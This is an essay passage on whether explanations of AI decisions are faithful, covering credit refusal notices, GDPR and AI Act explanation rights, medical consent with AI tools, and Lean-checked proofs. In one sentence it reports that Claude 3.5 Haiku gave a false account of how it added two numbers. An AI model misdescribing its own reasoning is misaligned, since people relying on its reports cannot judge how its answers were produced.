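Many applicants also receive a second list of reasons, which explains their credit score. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit checks. The score may be only part of the lender's decision, so the CFPB doesn't accept these factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons.

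The phrase "actually scored" suits an old-fashioned scorecard, which gives each factor a fixed number of points. The points a factor scored are the difference it made. In a machine-learning model, the two can differ because the effect of one factor may depend on the others. The model can use a factor that makes no difference to a particular applicant's result.

If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must relate to facts in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. It is easier to check whether the officer reviewed those facts than whether they influenced the decision. If the application went through both a scoring model and a loan officer, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if the model neither approved nor refused the application.

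False reasons can conceal discrimination. In November 2023 the CFPB settled with Citibank over allegations that the bank had refused applicants because of their Armenian origin. Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bank also allegedly failed to give these applicants accurate reasons. An applicant who got an ordinary-looking reason would have had little cause to suspect discrimination.

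### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, a CFPB circular confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give accurate and specific reasons in their notices. A second, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), warned lenders against relying on the sample forms when the listed reasons didn't fit. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

Although the CFPB has withdrawn its explanation of the duty, the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation still require lenders to give accurate reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to explain. The note to the sample forms still contains the warning about ticking the nearest reason. Lenders may reasonably wonder how willing the CFPB is to enforce the duty now that it has withdrawn its own warnings about it.

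The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a larger change, made in April 2026, when a new rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful if it harmed one group more than others without a legitimate business reason, even if nobody intended it. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and set limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The duty to send notices remains in place.

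On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn these three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, and the notices are not part of the dispute.

The new rule probably makes accurate notices more important. Without the effects test, someone who complains under Regulation B has to show that the lender treated her differently because of, say, her sex. Her complaint depends on the lender's actual reasons, and the notice may be the only statement of those reasons she receives.

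### The European right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. According to the Maltese data protection authority, IDPC, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this ruling wasn't sure what the company had to do, so it asked the EU's Court of Justice.

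The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, so that she can understand which data it used and how. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to challenge the decision.

Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), giving a refused applicant a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. But it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. This bears on which kind of faithfulness she needs, since a true account of the model's behaviour could pass the test even when a perfect account of its mechanism would fail.

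A credit agency may not be able to give that account on its own. It knows how different data would have changed the score, but the phone company decides which score is good enough.

Companies often reply that their scoring methods are trade secrets. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company making this claim must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This also gives the authority or court a chance to check whether the explanation is true.

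The GDPR right covers decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a person decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The trade association Leaseurope notes that high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a bank could not send the applicant to its software supplier.

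"Main elements" could mean the factors that decided the outcome or just the headings in the file. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues for more than headings in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says people must be able to use the explanation to challenge the decision.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, the EU had postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, and the new date for credit scoring is December 2, 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk,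 so a lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of such systems. Until this is settled, an applicant whose refusal was fully automated would be wise to rely on the GDPR as well.

### A notice that names the wrong two reasons

Both legal systems require a true account of what counted in the decision, but neither specifies exactly how to determine it. Shanklin and colleagues show how much this leaves open by examining a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing notices. The bank later filed a patent application for the method, which uses baseline Shapley. This technique is related to SHAP and compares the applicant with one approved reference profile.

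In their example, an applicant has a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning that she is using most of her credit limit. Together these add 4 to her log-odds of default, but either alone would add nothing. (If p is the probability of default, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and adding 4 multiplies the odds by about 55.) Late payments add another 3, and many recent credit checks, or inquiries, add 2.5, so her log-odds are 9.5 above those of the reference profile.

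| Factor | Share under baseline Shapley | Fall in log-odds if she corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Like SHAP, baseline Shapley averages each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could change from the reference profile's values to hers. Whichever of credit history and utilisation changes later produces the whole increase of 4. Each changes later in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 2. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries.

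But correcting either of the other two factors would help her more. Suppose the bank lends to anyone no more than 6 above the reference profile, and her utilisation figure is wrong because of a clerical error. Correcting it would bring her down to 5.5 and get her the loan, but the notice gives her no reason to check it. If she got the late payments removed instead, she would be at 6.5 and the bank would refuse her again.

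The arithmetic is correct. The Shapley shares add up to 9.5, which is the whole gap between her and the reference profile. The figures in the last column add up to 13.5 because they count the joint effect twice. The notice is accurate if it means that these two factors account for the largest shares of the gap, but not if it means that they are the two most worth correcting. She can't tell from a bare list of factors which is meant.

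Ranking factors by the last column would fail for some models. These have the opposite pattern, in which a penalty applies if either of two facts is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a bank that tested them one at a time would name neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. They conclude that a bank using Shapley shares has to explain why dividing up the gap should determine which factors it tells an applicant about.

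In their example, the bank could easily avoid the problem by naming all four reasons in the notice. Regulation B sets no fixed number, and the CFPB advises only that more than four are unlikely to help. The bank could also say that credit history and utilisation counted against her in combination. With dozens of factors, it would have to leave some out, and the choice of method would again affect which reasons it gave.

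### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

The same problem explains why two measures of faithfulness can rank explanations in opposite orders. To measure sufficiency, a tester keeps the factors an explanation names, replaces everything else with the reference values and checks whether the bad score remains. To measure comprehensiveness, the tester replaces only the named factors and checks whether the bad score goes away.

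Suppose a model adds 5 to the log-odds if an applicant has a bankruptcy, an unpaid court judgment, or both, and adds 3 for a low income. An applicant with all three has log-odds 8 above the reference profile. One notice lists only her bankruptcy, and another lists only her income.

With only the bankruptcy left in place, she is still at 5. With only the low income, she is at 3, so the first notice is better on sufficiency. The second notice is better on comprehensiveness, because removing the low income takes off 3, while removing the bankruptcy changes nothing, since the court judgment still triggers the penalty. Both results are correct because the two measures test different things.

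Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in a common form and found that they differed in the same few respects. They argue that the word "faithful" is incomplete until someone settles what the explanation claims about the model, which altered cases test that claim, and how to combine the results into one verdict. They don't regard the measures as rival theories of faithfulness, or as more or less accurate ways of measuring the same thing. A bank should choose between them according to what the explanation is for.

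Their argument covers only behaviour, since all eight measures compare a model's outputs on different inputs. They also limit it to feature attributions and lists of important factors. It is convincing within those limits, and it gives an applicant's lawyer good reason to ask any bank that calls its notices faithful which claim they are faithful to.

### Choosing the comparison applicant

The reasons a bank gives for refusing an applicant depend on whom it compares her with. Under Regulation B, the bank can list the factors on which she scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. It can also use other methods that produce substantially similar results.

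The choice of comparison group can change the reason the bank gives. Suppose the applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history, where more is better. Applicants who only just passed averaged 25 and 42, so her biggest shortfall is in credit history, and the bank would name that. If the bank compared her with very strong applicants, who averaged 50 and 45, it would name income instead. She might then spend a year trying to earn a salary that the bank never required.

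Shanklin and colleagues recommend comparing a refused applicant with one who would only just be approved, because the notice should explain why the bank refused her rather than approved her. The Wells Fargo method allows this comparison, although its published example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. The average of all applicants is also a doubtful choice, because a bank that refuses most applicants might refuse the average one too.

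Averaging the applicants who only just passed, factor by factor, can produce a profile that a complicated model would reject. The bank should run the profile through the model before using it for comparison, to make sure that it passes.

### Testing a notice

A bank can test a notice before sending it, by changing the factors it names and running the model again.

1. Use the same version of the model and the same data as in the original decision.
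2. Change one named factor to the comparison applicant's value, along with anything calculated from it. For example, a higher income also lowers debt as a share of income. Record the new score and decision.
3. Do the same for each factor that the notice leaves out.
4. Change the factors in pairs, to find effects that depend on more than one.

The notice in Shanklin and colleagues' example would pass the second step, because correcting the late payments or inquiries lowers the log-odds, but it would fail the third, because correcting the utilisation figure lowers them further. A bank that checked only the factors named in the notice would miss this.

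If changing a named factor has no effect, the reason may be false, or a second bad fact may be keeping the penalty in place. The fourth step can distinguish these two cases. A model with 100 factors has 4,950 pairs to test, which is not many reruns for an ordinary scoring model, but testing pairs could still miss effects that depend on three or more factors.

### Telling the applicant what would have worked

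The bank can also use the reruns to give advice, through the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. A counterfactual can show the applicant which way to change a figure and by how much, which the single word "utilisation" does not. American law doesn't require this much detail, but counterfactuals closely fit the EU Court's suggestion of explaining how different data would have led to a different result.

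The main limit is that several counterfactuals can be true at once. With a cut-off of 6, the applicant in Shanklin and colleagues' example would have got the loan in any of these cases:

- she had a longer credit history;
- she was using less of her credit limit;
- she had neither the late payments nor the inquiries.

Every change in each item on the list is necessary, and the bank could truthfully give her any of the items, but some would be more useful to her than others. She might be able to pay down a card in a month, but she can't make her credit history grow faster. If the late payments belong to someone else, she needs to know about them, even though removing them would not be enough unless the inquiries were removed too. The bank doesn't know which entries are wrong, and it may prefer the reason that suits it best.

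Wachter and her co-authors sensibly suggest giving people several counterfactuals. The bank should include at least one change the applicant could make soon, list every entry in the applicant's file whose correction could have changed the result, and date the advice. A useful letter might read: "Under the model we used on March 3, we would have approved you if you had been using under 30% of your credit limit. We would also have approved you with a longer credit history, or without the late payments and recent credit checks on your file. If any of these entries is wrong, you can send us the correction and we will run your application again."

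## Informing a patient's consent

A patient gets an explanation before the decision and uses it to decide for herself, whereas a refused loan applicant gets one after the bank has decided. A patient choosing between an operation and waiting mostly needs to know what each could do to her.

### What a doctor has to disclose

In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a young American sued because his doctor hadn't warned him that surgery for back pain might paralyse him. The court held that a doctor must disclose a treatment's material risks, the alternatives, and what will probably happen without treatment. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. Even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material. But the doctor doesn't have to list every remote risk, or dangers that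 most people know about, such as infection.

American states divide about evenly between this standard and an older one based on what a reasonable doctor would normally disclose (Cohen, *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk. The doctor believed that most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, and that this would be against their interests. The baby was injured during the birth. The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor may not withhold a risk to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor disagrees with.

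The Court added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. A percentage alone can't determine whether a risk is material, because a patient may also weigh how the injury would affect her life and what her alternatives are. The doctor has to explain all this in terms the patient can follow, and "bombarding" her with technical information doesn't fulfil the duty.

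Whether a court finds that a warning would have changed a patient's decision can depend on which risk it asks about. The lower courts asked what Mrs Montgomery would have done if she had known of the very small chance of a grave injury to the baby, and concluded that she would still have chosen a vaginal birth. The Supreme Court asked what she would have done if she had known that the baby's shoulders might get stuck, and her doctor had testified that she would then have requested a caesarean.

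*Montgomery* requires a doctor to explain why she considers one option medically better than the others. This explanation is a justification, and she can give it without describing how she formed that view. Neither judgment requires her to explain how a treatment works in the body.

A doctor's motives can still matter if she has something to gain. Cohen describes a 1990 California case, Moore v. Regents, in which a doctor removed a patient's spleen without telling him that he planned to develop a commercial cell line from it. The court held that doctors must disclose research or financial interests that may affect their judgement. There may have been excellent medical reasons for the operation, but the patient was relying on the doctor to have only his health in mind.

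### Medicines that nobody can fully explain

Babic and colleagues' example of paracetamol fits consent law well. Doctors have used the drug for more than a century, and researchers still disagree about how it relieves pain, according to *Paracetamol and Caffeine Combination in Pain Management* (2025). The review *Paracetamol* (2026) recounts that later studies largely failed to confirm the theory that it works in humans by blocking an enzyme called COX-3. Many researchers now think it acts mainly in the brain and spinal cord, but *The analgesic paracetamol metabolite AM404 acts peripherally* (2025) reports experiments on rats in which a substance the body makes from the drug blocked pain signals in nerves elsewhere in the body.

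If the results of the rat experiments hold for people, many doctors have been giving their patients the wrong explanation of how the drug works. This probably didn't invalidate anyone's consent, because the error didn't change how much pain the drug relieved, how dangerous an overdose was, or what alternatives the patients had.

The philosopher Alex John London used similar cases in 2019 to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with a convincing explanation have also harmed people. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where medical knowledge is incomplete,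 careful testing is better evidence than an explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate tool because its results can be explained will miss some diagnoses, and it needs to show that patients benefit in some other way.

This argument is strong only for tools that have passed the right tests. A paracetamol tablet is the same in every hospital, but an AI tool can become much less accurate when it is used with different patients or scanners. London accepts this and would restrict each tool to the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

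Another weakness of the comparison is that some AI tools, unlike paracetamol, make recommendations, and somebody has to decide what those recommendations should aim for.

### Whose values and whose reasons

*Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) describes two tools with debatable aims. IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured cancer treatments likely to lengthen life over those most likely to preserve its quality. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses that keep blood sugar under control, but pursuing that goal can make blood sugar fall dangerously low. Critics such as Rosalind McDougall and Jonathan Birch say these tools can introduce values the patient doesn't share into the consultation.

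Cohen gives an example of why this might matter. A man with prostate cancer could have surgery or wait under active surveillance. His doctor recommends surgery and explains that it may leave him impotent or incontinent, but doesn't mention that the recommendation came from an AI system. Suppose the system ranks treatments by expected survival. The man might gladly give up some months of life to avoid the side effects, yet he will probably take the recommendation as advice about what is best for him. To correct this, the doctor only needs to know what the system's developers built it to maximise, not how it calculates its recommendations.

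Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and nobody expects doctors to disclose which textbooks influenced them. He thinks the threat to patients is negligible as long as the doctor knows which values a tool contains and discusses the options properly. With this condition he concedes most of what the critics want, because a doctor who meets it will tell the man that surgery offers the best chance of a long life but a worse chance of a comfortable one, whether or not she mentions the AI.

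Patients may also want reasons they can discuss. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, imagines a radiologist whose AI system gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer. The system also produces a heat map, which colours the parts of the scan that supposedly influenced the result most. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist realises she can't say.

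Hatherley argues that telling patients about the AI would not solve this problem, since the doctor still couldn't explain its answer. If she can only say "the AI told me so", she has relied on it too much. He is right that disclosure doesn't solve the problem, but the patient still needs an answer. The radiologist could describe what she sees on the scan, such as a nodule that has an irregular edge and has grown since last year. Or she could say how often patients with the same AI score turn out to have cancer. That figure is probably enough for a patient deciding whether to have another scan, but one deciding whether to have part of a lung removed would reasonably want the description as well.

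Even approximate explanations of the tool can help with this conversation. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that a doctor who can predict how a tool's output would change with different data partly understands the tool, and can explain her own reasoning better. Cohen suggests that doctor and patient might even change the details together and see how the recommendation changes. Doctors already use simple online calculators to estimate a very premature baby's chance of survival from facts such as its sex and whether the mother received steroids. For this purpose, the explanation has to be behaviourally faithful, but nobody needs to know the mechanism. Cohen also warns that few doctors have the time, and that the exercise could make patients trust a tool more without resolving their real concerns.

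### Whether to mention the AI

Cohen's reading of American law is that doctors generally don't have to tell patients that AI helped them form a recommendation. A doctor draws on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the last 30 patients she saw, and the law doesn't make her list them. He thinks a duty to disclose is more plausible in some circumstances:

- The patient asks whether the doctor relied on AI, and the doctor falsely denies it.
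- The AI effectively makes the decision. In Perna v. Pirozzi (1983), a court let a man sue after he asked for a particular surgeon and that surgeon's colleagues operated instead.
- The doctor has no good evidence that the tool works. Patients would want to know if she had consulted an astrologer, and an untested AI system may be no better.
- The hospital uses the tool to save money, not to improve care.
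- The tool is especially opaque.
- The case involves surgery.

He isn't sure that a patient would win even in these cases. One court rejected a consent claim from a patient who had asked about her surgeon's experience and received a misleading answer, though it suggested she might sue for fraud.

Disclosure is a poor remedy for an untested tool. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, argue that if a doctor has reason to think a tool is faulty, a patient's permission doesn't make it acceptable to use. Patients can't evaluate the tool, and the hospital shouldn't pass that job to them. Once a tool has proved safe, effective and fair, it makes sense to ask which uses a patient should be able to refuse. A patient can decline to talk to a chatbot that screens for depression, but usually neither she nor her doctor can opt out of software that scans every patient's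 records for signs of sepsis.

Hatherley rejects any general ethical duty to disclose the use of AI for decision support. In his view, most of the risks people want doctors to disclose are either too small to matter or serious enough that the hospital should fix them before using the tool. He also worries that a hospital could use disclosure as an excuse when a badly chosen tool harms someone. These are good arguments against a standard notice that AI "may assist in your care", but not against telling a patient how often the tool is wrong, because she can use that information.

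Many patients do want to know. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, report these results from recent surveys of American adults:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI | 60% |
| Say it is "very true" that they would want notice of AI in their care | 63% |
| Trust health systems to use AI responsibly | About a third |
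| Have low expectations that AI will improve important aspects of their care | 70–80% |

Mello and colleagues take such figures as evidence that many patients would think differently about care if they knew AI had guided it. But someone can want to know a fact that wouldn't change her decision. Cohen proposed a better test, which would give people the same medical recommendation with and without a mention of AI and compare how many accept it. Hatherley said in 2024 that there was no evidence that people's distrust of algorithms extends to doctors who use them.

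Attitudes also vary a lot between countries. Cohen cites a 2017 survey of over 11,000 people that asked whether they would let a robot perform major surgery if studies showed it did better than a doctor. In Nigeria 69% were willing, compared with 27% in the UK. Even a large majority can't settle what a doctor must disclose. Hatherley points out that in a homophobic society many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but that wouldn't oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality.

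Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu proposed in 2026 that hospitals should sort black-box tools by the risk of using them, not by how easily people can interpret them. A hospital would assess how technically robust a tool is, how feasible it is to implement, and its likely harms and benefits, then treat it as standard, innovative or experimental, with more oversight at each level. These categories also seem a sensible guide to disclosure, because a patient whose doctor uses an experimental tool faces risks that nobody has measured properly.

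### What a positive result means

Suppose that a tool screens chest scans for lung cancer. It flags 90% of the patients who have cancer, which is its sensitivity, and clears 90% of those who don't, which is its specificity. Of the patients it screens, 5% have cancer. For 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 |
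| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged patients have cancer, so a positive result is right about 32% of the time. In general,

chance of disease after a positive result = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of screened patients who have the disease. Here this gives 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32.

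A patient who hears that the tool is "90% accurate" could easily think she has a 90% chance of having cancer. The chance of cancer is material to her consent, because she might agree to surgery straight away at 90% but would probably want a biopsy first at 32%.

The tool's record in patients like her also matters. Suppose she has scars from an old lung infection, and the tool clears only 80% of healthy people with such scars. If the other figures stay the same, there would be 190 false alarms for every 45 correct ones, and her chance of having cancer would be about 19%. If she instead belongs to a group of heavy smokers, 20% of whom have cancer, and the tool is as accurate as usual, her chance would be about 69%.

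The cut-off for flagging a scan reflects a value judgement. Suppose a more cautious setting raises sensitivity to 98% but lowers specificity to 70%. Among the 1,000 patients, the tool would find four more cancers but produce 190 more false alarms, and a positive result would be right only about 15% of the time. Some patients would accept that trade-off and others would not.

As with the lending models, how the tool works makes no difference here, because two tools with the same record in patients like her leave her with the same chance of cancer and the same options. If nobody has tested the tool on patients like her, experts might get some idea of its reliability from how it works, but the patient needs to know that its error rate for people like her is unknown.

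The patient in Ankolekar's example can take the 87% at face value only if about 87 of every 100 patients with that score turn out to have cancer. A tool can report 87% even when the true rate is different. Ankolekar advises telling patients what a system recommends, what its confidence means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are.

### When a false explanation spoils consent

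The tool flags a woman's scan, and its heat map highlights a spot in her left lung. Her surgeon says, "The tool found a suspicious area here, and we can remove it." She agrees to the operation because the area is small and the surgeon can remove all of it.

But the tool had relied on a label in the corner of the image, which showed that the scan came from a cancer clinic. In the training data, scans from that clinic had usually shown cancer. Replacing the highlighted spot with healthy-looking tissue and running the tool again would hardly have changed the score.

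The surgeon may have believed what she told the patient, since feature attribution can look plausible even for an untrained network. But the patient still has a false belief about what the operation can do for her. The tool's result gave her some reason to think she might have cancer, but no reason to think it was in that spot. Even if the surgeon described every risk of the operation correctly, the patient would still be wrong about its benefit.

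The test from *Montgomery* can be adapted to such cases. A false explanation spoils consent if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to the correction when deciding, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would. Applying the test means replacing the false statement with the true one and checking whether the risks, benefits or alternatives now look different enough to matter.

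This goes somewhat beyond the law, since the courts developed the test for risks that doctors fail to mention. Under *Canterbury*, a patient can win damages only if an undisclosed risk has harmed her and a prudent person who knew of it would have refused the treatment. The woman's consent could therefore be defective even if she has no claim for damages.

The rule should allow harmless simplifications. Suppose the surgeon says, "The tool compares your scan with thousands of others." This is false, because the tool used those scans to adjust its weights during training and doesn't access them now. But correcting the statement wouldn't change the patient's 32% chance of cancer or her choices, so her consent is still valid.

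The story about the suspicious area can also be harmless, for example if a biopsy has already found cancer in that spot. The biopsy then gives her a good reason for the operation, and it no longer matters what the tool relied on.

Some statements that sound routine are more serious. Suppose the surgeon says, "A radiologist has checked the scan and agrees." If the radiologist is as accurate as the tool, read the scan without knowing the tool's result, and tends to make different mistakes, her agreement raises the chance of cancer from 32% to 81%. If she saw the result first and went along with it, the chance is still about 32%. This is a realistic worry, because Ankolekar cites a study of mammograms in which wrong AI suggestions swayed even experienced radiologists. The patient needs to know whether the radiologist reached her opinion independently, but not how the radiologist or the tool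 reads a scan.

A faithful explanation can also mislead a patient. Rich Caruana and his colleagues reported in 2015 that a model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A doctor who tells such a patient that asthma lowered her risk score is describing the model correctly, but the patient may wrongly conclude that she can safely go home. The doctor also has to tell her that the low score applies only if she gets intensive care.

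## Checking an answer before relying on it

Someone about to act on an AI system's answer can use the system's explanation in two ways. She can treat it as an argument and check whether its steps are true and lead to the answer. Or she can treat it as a sign that the system works well and accept the answer because good reasoning seems to have produced it.

An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to show that an answer is correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but that account is still a sound argument that the answer is 95. It would be misleading as a sign of how well the system works, because reasons the model didn't use are not evidence about the process that produced its answer.

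### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof is good if each step follows from the ones before, whether its author found it by insight, by luck or by working backwards from the answer.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a proof that Claude wrote in 11 days using Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, far more than anyone could read.

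The proof assistant Lean checks proofs so that nobody has to read them. The author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program at Lean's core then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does no harm if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

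Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't have to match anyone else's to be valid. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of it with the papers it cites. Some of the proof's intermediate results cover only the special cases it needs, and others use different definitions from those papers. It still proves the theorem, even though it would be an unreliable guide to the papers.

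Lean doesn't check whether a statement is the one the user wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a line of code stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but in Lean 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the line as a properly written statement but would reject any attempted proof, because the statement is false. Claude's version requires a, b and c to be greater than 0.

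Code that states something true but weaker than the advertised result is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these is the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw it beside the paper could easily assume that it did.

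Checking the statement can be a big job. The company Axiom Math has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof passes Lean's check, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

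Somebody also has to run the checker. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he wouldn't vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker itself can have faults. Lean has had at least one bug of the kind that could let an invalid proof through, though Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to sneak one past a checker. The checker is also a single small program, which experts can inspect much more easily than 13 million lines of proof.

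Proofs about software have similar limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). They establish that 239 test programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). This holds for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of one type of processor running Linux.

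These checks don't establish that a library works correctly. An image library could pass them and still turn every photograph green. Passing might be enough for a company worried about hackers, but not for a hospital that uses the library to display scans.

### Explanations as a reason for trust

Most AI answers don't come with a proof, and people often use the explanation to judge whether the system is trustworthy. Researchers have tested in experiments whether explanations help people make this judgment correctly.

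*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) is the best known of the older studies. Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI system suggested an answer. For some participants, it also highlighted the words that had influenced it most or, on the logic questions, gave an argument in plain English.

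The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because in earlier studies the AI had been much more accurate. In one of those studies, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with help from an AI that gave explanations. But the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so leaving the people out would have been more accurate.

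When people and AI were about equally accurate, they did better together than either did alone. But adding explanations didn't help significantly more than just showing how confident the AI was. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. In a pilot study, this was less of a problem when the AI highlighted words supporting both verdicts, probably because people then noticed the evidence against its answer.

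The explanations in this experiment gave people little warning of a mistake, but *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that did. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians judged two cases alone and six with an AI model's predictions. In three of those six, the model had been deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw the models' explanations, which were heat maps.

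Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted features that reflect age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. The heat maps were therefore broadly faithful and showed the model's fault, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

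The heat maps may have helped a little with the biased models. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 would have left the clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no AI. A faithful explanation works as a warning only if the reader understands it and knows what to do about it, and a busy clinician may not.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which areas of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

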